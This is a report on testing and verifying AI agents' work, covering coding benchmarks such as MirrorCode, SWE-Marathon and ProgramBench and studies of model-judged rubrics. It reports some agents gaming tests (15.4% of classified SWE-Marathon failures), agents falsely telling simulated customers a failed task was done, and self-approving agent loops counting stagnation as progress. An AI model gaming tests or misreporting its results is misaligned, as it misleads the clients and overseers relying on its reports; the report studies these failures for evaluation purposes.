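Combining tests can make up for their weaknesses. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a post by Cognition, which sells a coding agent, quotes a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a software library for analyzing networks. One hidden test compares the new program's answers with NetworkX's, and another requires it to be at least 5,000 times as fast on average. A copy of NetworkX would pass the first test, and a program that instantly returns random answers would pass the second, but a program that passes both is probably useful.

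A reference program can also set the performance threshold. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its designers deleted the key code from the software behind 48 published computer science papers, asked agents to write something better within five hours, and used the deleted code as the hidden standard. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard on 28 of the 48 tasks.

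Adding tests helps less when they come from the same source. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on coding agents, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. For risky changes, Bhati recommends different kinds of evidence, such as security scans, tests written by people and a trial on a few users. More tests from the agent itself may add little. In one experiment Bhati describes, agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and prompting them to write more did not significantly change the results.

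### The argument from cheap checking

People often explain agents' success in programming and mathematics by the low cost of checking the results. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable if checking its solution is far easier than finding one. For an agent at work, the argument has four premises:

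1. Checking a result costs much less than producing one.
2. Each attempt has a reasonable chance of being right.
3. The test accepts right results and rejects nearly all wrong ones.
4. The agent can run the test during the work, as often as it needs to.

If all four conditions hold, the agent can keep trying until a result passes the test, and that result will almost certainly be right. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) applies this reasoning to programming, mathematics and web search, where it is easy to run the code, check the proof or open the cited page.

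The cost of checking matters most when the agent is often wrong. If an attempt costs *g*, a check costs *v* and each attempt is right with probability *q*, a perfect test gives an expected cost per right result of

(*g* + *v*) / *q*

If each attempt by an agent costs $2, an automatic check costs 10 cents, and one attempt in ten is right, a right result costs $21 on average. If a person has to check each attempt for $50 instead, it costs $520. When nine attempts in ten are right, these averages fall to about $2.30 and $58. A more reliable agent can therefore make a task affordable even if each check costs the same.

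A success test that is quick to run is not enough if the agent has no practical way to find a solution that passes it. A computer can check the factors of a very large number in a split second by multiplying them, but finding those factors can be practically impossible, and much of the internet's security depends on this difficulty.

Wei claims that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this "verifier's law." The claim supports the second premise because it concerns how models learn rather than how they work on a single project. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely, so developers need a test that can score huge numbers of attempts. Wei looks for tasks where people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely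 tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Training may also make a model good at a kind of work for which a particular client has no test. Conversely, a company can build a test for one unusual project, as the hotel company did with its recorded requests, and the agent can use it even if no model was ever trained on anything similar.

### Tasks without a cheap test

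Many tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. Checking is also hard when a requirement covers every possible case. For example, no number of failed attacks can prove that a program is secure, since the next one might succeed.

For other tasks, writing the test can be most of the work. In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a given input, and the "oracle problem" is that testers often don't have one. To test a program that finds the shortest delivery route through a thousand towns, someone would need to already know the shortest route. Testers can sometimes check a relation between outputs instead. For example, adding a road to the map should never make the shortest route longer, so a program that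 returns a longer route after a road is added must be wrong, although passing this check doesn't prove that a program is correct.

Good tests are expensive to write, even for experts who know what they want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's benchmark of whether an agent's code is good enough for a project to accept. The developers who wrote its tasks spent more than 40 hours on each one. An ordinary project doesn't need tests strict enough to rank the best models, but its tests can still be expensive. At $100 an hour, 40 hours adds $4,000 to the cost of a single result, or about $67 to each of 60 similar ones. A strict test is therefore easier to justify for a plan with many similar units.

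The argument also does not explain why models have improved at work that is hard to check, such as METR's task of designing AI evaluations. Some of the skill may carry over from easily checked tasks, and developers can also train models on the judgments of people or other models. The argument shows that an easy-to-run test helps an agent succeed. An agent may still succeed without one, but the client then has more trouble finding out whether it did.

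Researchers have the same trouble measuring progress on such work. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes that evaluations of hard-to-verify tasks often have to use imperfect model judges, and guesses that most people rely on their daily experience with the models instead. "Hard to verify" also covers very different problems, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter on the post predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds. The cost formula gives a reason to expect this, since paying more for verification helps only when a check exists.

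### Code that passes the tests but is not ready to use

Programming has some of the best automatic tests outside mathematics, so it is a good place to measure how much such tests miss. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work as a whole is ready to use. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent could not see the automatic tests, which came from the developers' own solutions.

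The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took.

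A sample of four is too small to reliably estimate what share of passing submissions is ready to merge. If the true share were half, a sample that size would still contain no mergeable ones about one time in 16. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the maintainers who decide which changes those projects accept.

A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems. All but 31 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know who had written which patch.

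The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A 34% acceptance rate, for example, would become 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic pass rate was still an average of 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

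The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise after review. METR therefore does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the pass rate, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

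The study also shows how inconsistent human review can be. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, even though their own projects had once accepted them. Yet they rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptance, so at least about half of the rejected patches must have come close. A plan that sends every unit to a person should specify which faults justify a rejection, or the agent may spend much of its time on one reviewer's preferences.

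In METR's sample, the automatic tests rarely rejected good work. The maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. However, Bhati reports that an OpenAI audit of the same benchmark found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. OpenAI had chosen tasks that a leading model did not consistently solve, and a task with a faulty test is likely to end up in that group.

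Evidence from everyday use also supports the findings of METR's studies, though less directly. According to Bhati, Stanford researchers collected 6,000 real sessions with coding agents and found that 44% of the code the agents wrote remained in the changes users saved. But users discard code for many reasons, including changing their minds.

### Testing for unstated requirements

FrontierCode tries to close the gap by adding the maintainers' standards to the test. Lu and colleagues combine ordinary tests with limits on which files an agent may change and rubrics that a model uses to grade the work. They also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass there cannot detect the fault the agent was supposed to repair.

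In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the others directly to the error output. Users saw the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer's rubric finds this fault, which a test of the program's current behavior cannot.

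In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version, FrontierCode 2.0, with larger changes and 43% more criteria that a patch must meet. Some of the criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, an open model, had fairly similar scores on version 1.1, at 54.6% and 44.2%. On version 2.0 they scored 45.5% and 17.7%.

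Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's comparison, at 45.5%. A patch scores zero if it fails any required criterion, and otherwise gets credit for the share of the rubric it satisfies. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts therefore met every requirement for merging, and the share is probably higher. Up to 54.5% contained a fault serious enough to prevent a merge, on tasks that Cognition chose for their difficulty.

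### Business tasks and feedback during the work

Many business tasks have no hidden test suite. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested agents on two such kinds of task, turning 33 professional web designs into working pages and producing 183 chapters of teaching material, such as narrated videos, from supplied sources. Experts wrote a workflow for each kind, which both guided the agent and supplied the criteria for scoring it. One criterion is "Created the list of colors and fonts before building components", which a judge can check in the record of the run.

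Three models scored how well the agents had followed the web design workflow. Gupta and Chandwani used Cohen's kappa to measure how much the models agreed, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a model and 0.60 with four written by experts. Agreement may have improved because experts wrote the rubrics, but having fewer rubrics may have helped too.

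Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. A human expert compared the finished pages in pairs and rated them, and on individual runs the expert's agreement with the model judge was only 0.08. Averaged over many runs, the expert and the models agreed that one of the three agent systems was worse than the other two. A model-scored rubric may therefore be good enough for choosing between agents but too unreliable for deciding whether a particular unit of work is finished, which is what an unattended plan needs. This evidence comes from a single expert, whose ratings may be noisy.

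Ranking outputs also does not show whether the best one is good enough. The expert gave a passing grade to only 60% of the pages that won their comparisons.

LH-Bench also fed the results of automatic checks back to the agents as they worked. If a web page failed to load, for example, the agent could receive a diagnosis and the next action to take. Across 96 runs on the web designs, agents recovered from 415 of 590 errors (70.3%). They recovered from 30 of 33 syntax errors and all 11 build errors, for which software usually reports the file and line, but from only one of six configuration errors, where the messages were vague.

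Gupta and Chandwani conclude that recovery depends mainly on the quality of the feedback. The pattern is consistent with this, but configuration errors may also be harder to repair. Codex also had the highest recovery rate of the three systems, at 74.0%, even though it was the only one that worked from raw output without the automatic diagnoses. To test the conclusion, an experiment would have to give the same agent the same errors with and without precise messages.

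### Turning "write a sound market analysis" into tests

Suppose a company that makes electric cargo bikes is deciding whether to start selling them in Poland, and asks an agent to "write a sound market analysis". No program can test whether an analysis is sound, but the company can test several of the things it means by "sound".

| What the company wants | Test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
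| True figures | A separate agent finds each figure in the cited passage | The source is wrong or measures something else |
| A correct estimate of market size | A spreadsheet reproduces the total, and a second method gives a result within 25% | Both methods use the same bad assumption |
| No missing competitors | The report includes all ten firms on a hidden list from the sales staff | The sales staff missed one too |
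| A recommendation that follows from the evidence | A reviewer who sees only the evidence reaches the same recommendation | The report left out the evidence against it |
| Awareness of risk | The report states how far each main assumption can change before the recommendation does | The most important assumption is not on the list |
| A good decision | Sales in Poland after two years | The result comes too late to help |

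These tests take time to run. If the report makes 80 factual claims and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes almost seven hours. Checking 20 at random takes less than two hours, but if four of the 80 claims are wrong, the person has only a 69% chance of finding any of them. An agent could check all 80, and the person could then check a sample of the agent's work.

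The company can look for holes in the tests before using them. FrontierCode tests its rubrics with a deliberately bad solution to see whether it passes, and then with a good but unusual solution to see whether it is rejected. It also scores four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores distinguish them.

A bad report could still pass. It could have sources for its figures, correct sums and a full list of competitors, but recommend "entering cautiously with a local partner", which would be reasonable advice for almost any country. The company could also require the recommendation to name a price, a first city and a result that would make the company withdraw, but an agent can supply all of these without having thought much about Poland.

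An unusually good report might fail the tests. For example, it might argue that the company has misunderstood its customers, because parcel firms would buy the bikes and families would not, and so leave out the required estimate of the family market. The company could let the agent replace a required part if it explains why, but then someone would have to judge the explanation, and the tests were supposed to replace that kind of judgment.

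A model could attempt that judgment using a rubric, but LH-Bench gives a reason for caution. On the teaching material, the model judge preferred one system to another that human experts rated at least as high. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge weighted polish too heavily and accuracy too lightly. A model judge could make the same mistake with a polished but inaccurate market analysis.

The company can therefore let the agent handle the sources, the calculations and the list of competitors unattended. A person should decide before the run which customers and questions matter, and read the recommendation before the company spends money based on it.

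## How agents do on coding tasks worth weeks of human work

Two benchmarks from June 2026 test agents on software projects that would take a person weeks. The best model solved 56% of the tasks on MirrorCode, while no system solved more than 30% on SWE-Marathon. MirrorCode gives agents better ways to check their work, which might explain the gap, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, time limits and scoring. On a third benchmark, ProgramBench, none of the nine models in the original test solved any tasks, even though the tasks closely resemble MirrorCode's.

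### Rebuilding programs in MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, consists of 25 existing command-line programs, including Unix utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages. An agent has to write a new version of a program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original on any input, read the documentation and study example tests. It can also use a tool to score its code on the visible tests as often as it likes without ending the run.

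A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are held out, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes a more generous count from the MirrorCode paper, which takes the best run by any model on each program. That run passed every test on 17 of the 25 programs and more than 99% of the tests on four others.

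The best-known result is one of those near misses. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI reports that the best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for changing date annotations. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although many clients would accept the program and report the bug.

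Other runs were much longer. An attempt at one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. It probably didn't pass every test, since The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the largest of the three size groups. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Agents also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. The original program's line count is only a rough guide to difficulty. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, while Clark gives 87,000 lines for a program that only selects and reorders table columns, though that count presumably includes a lot of code the task doesn't need.

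A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that the benchmark is easier than the estimates of human time suggest, because most of the programs are collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time. If so, rebuilding gotree is closer to forty short tasks, with only short chains of dependency between them, than to one task that takes weeks. Epoch AI points out that the agent still has to devise a structure for the whole program, because it has no source code to translate piece by piece. These views are compatible, since an agent could choose a simple structure and then fill it in command by command, using the scoring tool to see which commands still fail.

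The models may also have memorized some of the code, since the programs are open source and their code was probably in the training data. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a harder test than the June one, and the scores aren't comparable. It leaves out the small programs and has agents rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each attempt is limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so the 19-day run would exceed the time limit. Epoch AI still says MirrorCode is not fully solved.

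### More varied projects in SWE-Marathon

The 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon are more varied. Eight are ports or copies of software libraries, five are copies of products such as a team chat service, five are machine learning projects and two are optimization problems. One task is to write a C compiler in Rust, which Desai and colleagues tested on 896 cases against the established compiler gcc. Another is to build a payments service that works with Stripe's own software. Estimates of the time an expert would need range from 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks.

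The researchers gave agents between 2 and 10 hours, depending on the task, and didn't tell them the limit. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, for 1,300 runs in all. Each combination's score comes from 100 runs, so a score near 30% has a standard error of at least 4.6 percentage points. A small difference between two systems' scores is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

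To find out why runs failed, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs, none of them from the product copies. They set aside 220 runs that had crashed before the agent acted or whose records were unclear. The other 526 had these causes:

| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 165 | 31.4% |
| The agent gamed the test | 81 | 15.4% |
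| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 21 | 4.0% |

A run with any sign of cheating went into the gaming category, even if its code also failed or its time ran out, so the shares for the other categories are somewhat too low. The last row also understates how often poor checking played a part. In 524 of the 526 failed runs, GPT-5.5 found some weakness in how the agent had checked its work, and Desai and colleagues suggest that better local testing could have exposed the faults. But nearly any agent that submits faulty work has missed something, so this finding can't show which failures better tests would have prevented.

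Repetition, measured as the longest streak of identical consecutive actions in a run, went with much lower pass rates. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the shortest streaks to 3.2% in runs with the longest, and in the harnesses for Kimi and Gemini it fell from about 10% to zero. One agent took the same action 877 times in a row. Repetition may be a symptom rather than a cause, because an agent that is already stuck tends to repeat itself, but a harness could still use it as a signal to stop the run or call a person.

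Repetition also wastes time. In Terminus 2, an open-source harness, 32% of actions exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Terminus 2 accounted for 63 of the 83 audited timeouts (76%). However, seven of the 13 systems used it, so it would be expected to account for about 54% if all the systems timed out equally often.

The earlier comparison of the cheapest and most expensive fifths of runs showed that using more tokens wasn't associated with better work. How strongly the two are related depends on the task. When agents translated a robot-control model from one machine learning library to another, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed ones 9.0 million. On a task about comparing biological networks, the medians were nearly equal, at 18.5 million and 19.5 million. These figures don't show that a lower token limit would help, because an agent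 that solves a problem quickly can stop early.

### Two hundred programs and no visible tests

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) also asked agents to rebuild programs, given a working copy of each one and its documentation. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agents could run the original freely but never saw the tests. Each run had a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps.

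None of the nine models fully solved any of the 200 programs. Opus 4.7 did best by a looser standard, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The median program had only 8,635 lines, about half the size of gotree, so size may explain the failures on FFmpeg but not the failures on every program.

The limits don't explain it either, because the agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per program, compared with the $251 it spent on gotree. GPT-5.4 made only 16 calls and typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step.

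Even the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests were much shorter than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines of code in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files. The tests compared only behavior, so the agents had no reason to organize the code for a later developer. The shorter programs may also leave out features that no test covers.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different programming language from the original, which should hurt a model that mostly copies remembered code. Scores fell for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and barely changed for the others. Copying therefore doesn't seem to explain the GPT models' scores. The test is imperfect, though, because a model can also translate code it remembers.

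### How the three designs differ

The table compares the original tests, all of which included Claude Opus 4.7.

| | MirrorCode | SWE-Marathon | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 25 program rebuilds | 20 varied projects | 200 program rebuilds |
| Specification | Running original, documentation and example tests | Written description of the outcome, sometimes with outside documentation | Running original and documentation |
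| Feedback during the work | Scoring tool for about two thirds of the tests | Visible checks on most tasks, less strict than the final ones | Only what the agent finds by running the programs |
| Limit | No time limit; 1 billion tokens, except on large programs | 2 to 10 hours, not disclosed to the agent | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| What counts as solved | Every test passes | The task's own checks pass, which may include speed or appearance | Every test passes |
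| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | Under 30% | 0% |

The model can't explain the differences in the last row, because it is the same in all three columns, but the harnesses differed.

### A written specification before the code

An original program that the agent can run is a very precise specification, but the agent has to choose the right inputs to try. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ProgramBench involving gomplate, a program that fills in text templates. GPT-5.5 listed all of gomplate's groups of functions at its fourth step, but it never mentioned six of them again in the remaining 25 steps and left them out of the finished program, which caused 126 tests to fail.

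The researchers tried to prevent such losses by adding a phase before coding. A first agent reads the documentation, experiments with the original and records its findings in a file, including error messages and unusual cases. A second agent then starts with an empty context window, reads this file and writes the program. The model, the coding harness and the 200 programs stayed the same. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

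| Model | Coding directly | Specification first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-5.5 gained most on the 29 hardest programs, where its average rose from 30.8% to 40.0%. It passed at least 95% of the tests on 13 programs, up from 3. The first agent also explored the original programs more thoroughly, running 55–58% of their code, compared with 49–55% for agents that started coding directly.

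This comparison comes closer than any other in these studies to changing only one thing, but the new phase also gave the system more time to work, with up to six hours for the first agent. Chen and colleagues argue that more computing alone wouldn't help, because the agents that coded directly stopped long before their limit. They didn't test an agent that had to keep exploring for just as long without writing a specification, so the gain may come partly from the written record and partly from the extra exploration.

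A better specification might also explain some of the gap between MirrorCode and SWE-Marathon. A MirrorCode agent that is unsure how an error message should read can run the original program to check. An agent copying a chat service from a written description may have no original to run. But specification can't explain most of the gap between MirrorCode and ProgramBench, since both supply the original program.

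### More time

Time limits mattered more in SWE-Marathon. If a system passed 30% of its runs and about 31% of its failures were timeouts, turning every timeout into a success would raise its pass rate to about 52%, still a little below Opus 4.7's score on MirrorCode. Longer limits would probably help less than that, because some of the agents that timed out were stuck. Telling agents the limit might also help, since an agent with two hours should plan differently from one with ten.

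*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, provides more direct evidence on time. The team gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including software, scientific problems, formal proofs and games. Agents could test their work themselves and also submit it to a hidden judge, which returned scores or comments. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score an agent had reached after *t* hours closely followed the curve

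*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^*β*)

Here *C* is the agent's ceiling, the score the curve approaches, *m* is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and *β* sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose *m* is two hours and *β* is 1. The agent then reaches 50% of its ceiling after two hours, 83% after ten hours and 99% after seven days. Raising the time limit from two hours to ten would therefore help this agent much more than adding another six days.

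The same kind of curve fitted 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. It describes averages, though, and on individual tasks agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. The curve also can't fall, because it tracks the best score so far, whereas an agent working without a judge might submit a later, worse version. The last few points of the score have little effect on an average, but they decide whether a program passes every test.

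The Seed team also found that a continuous run did better than several independent restarts. An independent restart discards the finished work as well as the old conversation, so this finding is compatible with the case for short units that begin with a clean context.

Agents can work for hours and still fail because a requirement is imprecise. On the first version of FrontierSWE, a benchmark from the company Proximal, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all of them, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. In one task, agents had to speed up part of an IBM language model, and only two runs came close to the speed of a hidden, optimized version. In most of the other runs, agents understood the model's design and found ways to speed up parts of it, but they couldn't make the whole thing fast while keeping its results accurate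 enough to pass the hidden checks. The agents had to choose the numerical precision, so they had to work out how much accuracy they could give up.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version of the benchmark, which has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig. Agents have up to 20 hours. Each run gets a score from 0 to 100%, and the leaderboard averages five runs per task. A leaderboard score of 50% could mean every project is half finished, so it can't be compared with a MirrorCode solve rate.

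### Stricter scoring and newer models

The same work can look very different under different scoring rules. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026), a leaderboard updated on November 19, reports results for newer models tested on the same 200 programs, with the same harness and limits, as in the original study.

| Model | Share of programs with every test passed | Share of programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Average share of tests passed |
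|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 19.0% | 63.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.5% | 50.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0% | 46.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.5% | 41.0% | 83.7% |

Opus 5.5 scores 87%, 65% or 18.5%, depending on the scoring rule. The strict rule also widens the differences between models. Fable 5.2 passed only 2.4 percentage points more of the tests than GPT-6 Astra, but it fully solved more than three times as many programs.

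None of these rules measures usefulness directly. Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can reveal a basic flaw, and that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of features that work. A client who needs a particular feature would have to check the tests for that feature.

Results therefore improved a lot with newer models, although the tests didn't change. Opus 4.7 still scores zero on the November leaderboard, while Fable 5.2 solved 19% of the programs. Part of the improvement may come from working longer, because Fable 5.2 spent about two hours on each program and Opus 4.7 spent 54 minutes. But more time isn't enough by itself, since Kimi K3 worked for an average of 5 hours and 42 minutes per program and solved only 2%.

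These results also help explain the original scores of zero. At least 38 of the 200 programs could be solved within six hours without visible tests, so the design didn't make success impossible. The older models either lacked the ability or stopped before using it.

### How much of the difference comes from verification

The comparison between MirrorCode and ProgramBench is more informative, because the tasks, the model and the pass rule are so similar. Agents in both could check their work by running the original program next to their own. In MirrorCode, they were also given a set of test inputs and a list of the ones that still failed. An agent that sees 40 failing tests has a clear reason to continue. In ProgramBench, an agent that had tried only the common commands could easily conclude that it had finished.

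Visible tests are therefore a plausible reason for much of the gap, but the benchmarks also differ in their programs, harnesses and how their designers wrote the tests. Yang and colleagues had an agent write tests to run as much of each program's code as possible. Those tests may include more obscure cases than MirrorCode's tests, which come partly from the programs' own test suites and real-world data.

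The best experimental support comes from the shorter tasks in *LongCLI-Bench*. Self-correcting agents did much better on these tasks than agents without help, but they also had more time.

The gap between MirrorCode and SWE-Marathon is harder to attribute to verification. Most SWE-Marathon tasks also gave agents visible checks, so access to feedback was not the main difference. MirrorCode's visible tests were probably a better guide to the final result, because the held-out tests made the same kind of comparison on other inputs. SWE-Marathon's final checks could be stricter than the visible ones or measure something else. For some of the product copies, a second agent also used the finished program and judged its interface, and a poor result could fail a run that had passed every other test. But SWE-Marathon's agents also had less time and more varied work, and no study has separated these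 effects.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give the same model the same programs, harness and budget, but let only half of the runs use the scoring tool. If the runs without the tool stopped earlier, the researchers could add a third group that also lacked it but had to work as long as the runs that had it. That would show how much of the benefit comes from the information in the tests and how much comes from keeping the agent from stopping too soon.

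## Whether an agent can judge its own progress

A run can end because a success test passes, because the agent declares the goal met, or because the budget runs out. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that supports all three. In its autonomous mode, the harness runs a test after every turn. If the test fails, the agent gets the output and tries again, until the test passes or the run reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. A user can instead set a goal, and the run continues until the agent marks it complete.

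An agent's claim that it has finished is only as reliable as its judgment. A run that exhausts its budget is even weaker evidence of whether the agent succeeded, because it may have finished without noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that have to move around and act on their surroundings. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts, but in 201 of them it never reported success and mostly kept moving.

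A harness can also combine a test with a judgment. In *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026), an agent that has to write a new file of formal mathematics can't finish just by declaring the work done. The file must first compile and contain no markers of unfinished proofs. A language model then judges whether it meets the goal. If the agent stops using tools three times in a row without passing, the run ends as a failure.

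### Honest mistakes about progress

Agents sometimes cheat on tests deliberately, but they also make honest mistakes about their progress. The simplest is stopping early. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three AI conferences over seven years, but claimed to be done after filling eight.

An agent can also call a feasible task impossible. The Fermat agents sometimes badly overestimated how long a step would take, and a more easily discouraged agent might have given up on it. This mistake is harder to detect than early stopping because a failed test shows that the result is missing, but not whether the agent could have produced it.

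Some agents mistake activity for progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a company that had agents work on its web service for six weeks, in 61 cycles. The system judged its own cycles and counted a new analysis as progress. It approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. The agents noticed the stagnation, but analyzing it also counted as progress.

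Finally, an agent may test part of its work and miss a required condition. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to restyle a document's headings using the word processor LibreOffice. The agent edited the underlying file directly, saw that the headings looked right and stopped. It scored zero because it had not followed the required procedure. In SWE-Marathon, 524 of the 526 classified failures showed some weakness in how the agent had checked its work.

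Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success after failing a task. Eight models handled 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, and 1,730 of these left the company's records in the wrong state. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had done what they asked.

On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. The customer's ability to check may explain the difference, but telecom was the only domain that allowed it and had just 15 false claims. The rate of false claims also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasoned at length before answering, but it explained why its action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

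### An experiment on stagnation

Park and Choi followed up the company's experience with a controlled experiment. An agent edited a small website to get as many signups as possible. A simulator calculated the signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up and the length of the text. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach.

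In each cycle the agent proposed one change, and an evaluator approved or rejected it. After a rejection, the site went back to the last approved version. The agent and the task stayed the same, but Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- Self-approval accepted any change that the agent made and gave a reason for.
- A stronger model read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject by default, but it could not see the signups.
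- A separate evaluator read the signup count and approved only changes that raised it.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles. The site started with about 33 signups, and the table gives averages per run.

| Evaluator | Changes approved, out of 6 | Approved changes that did not raise signups | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | 6.0 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
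| Separate evaluator with the signup count | 2.7 | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes didn't raise signups. In one run where the agent approved its own changes, the first three lifted signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer testimonials and similar material, which usually sounds like good marketing advice, but signups fell to 91.

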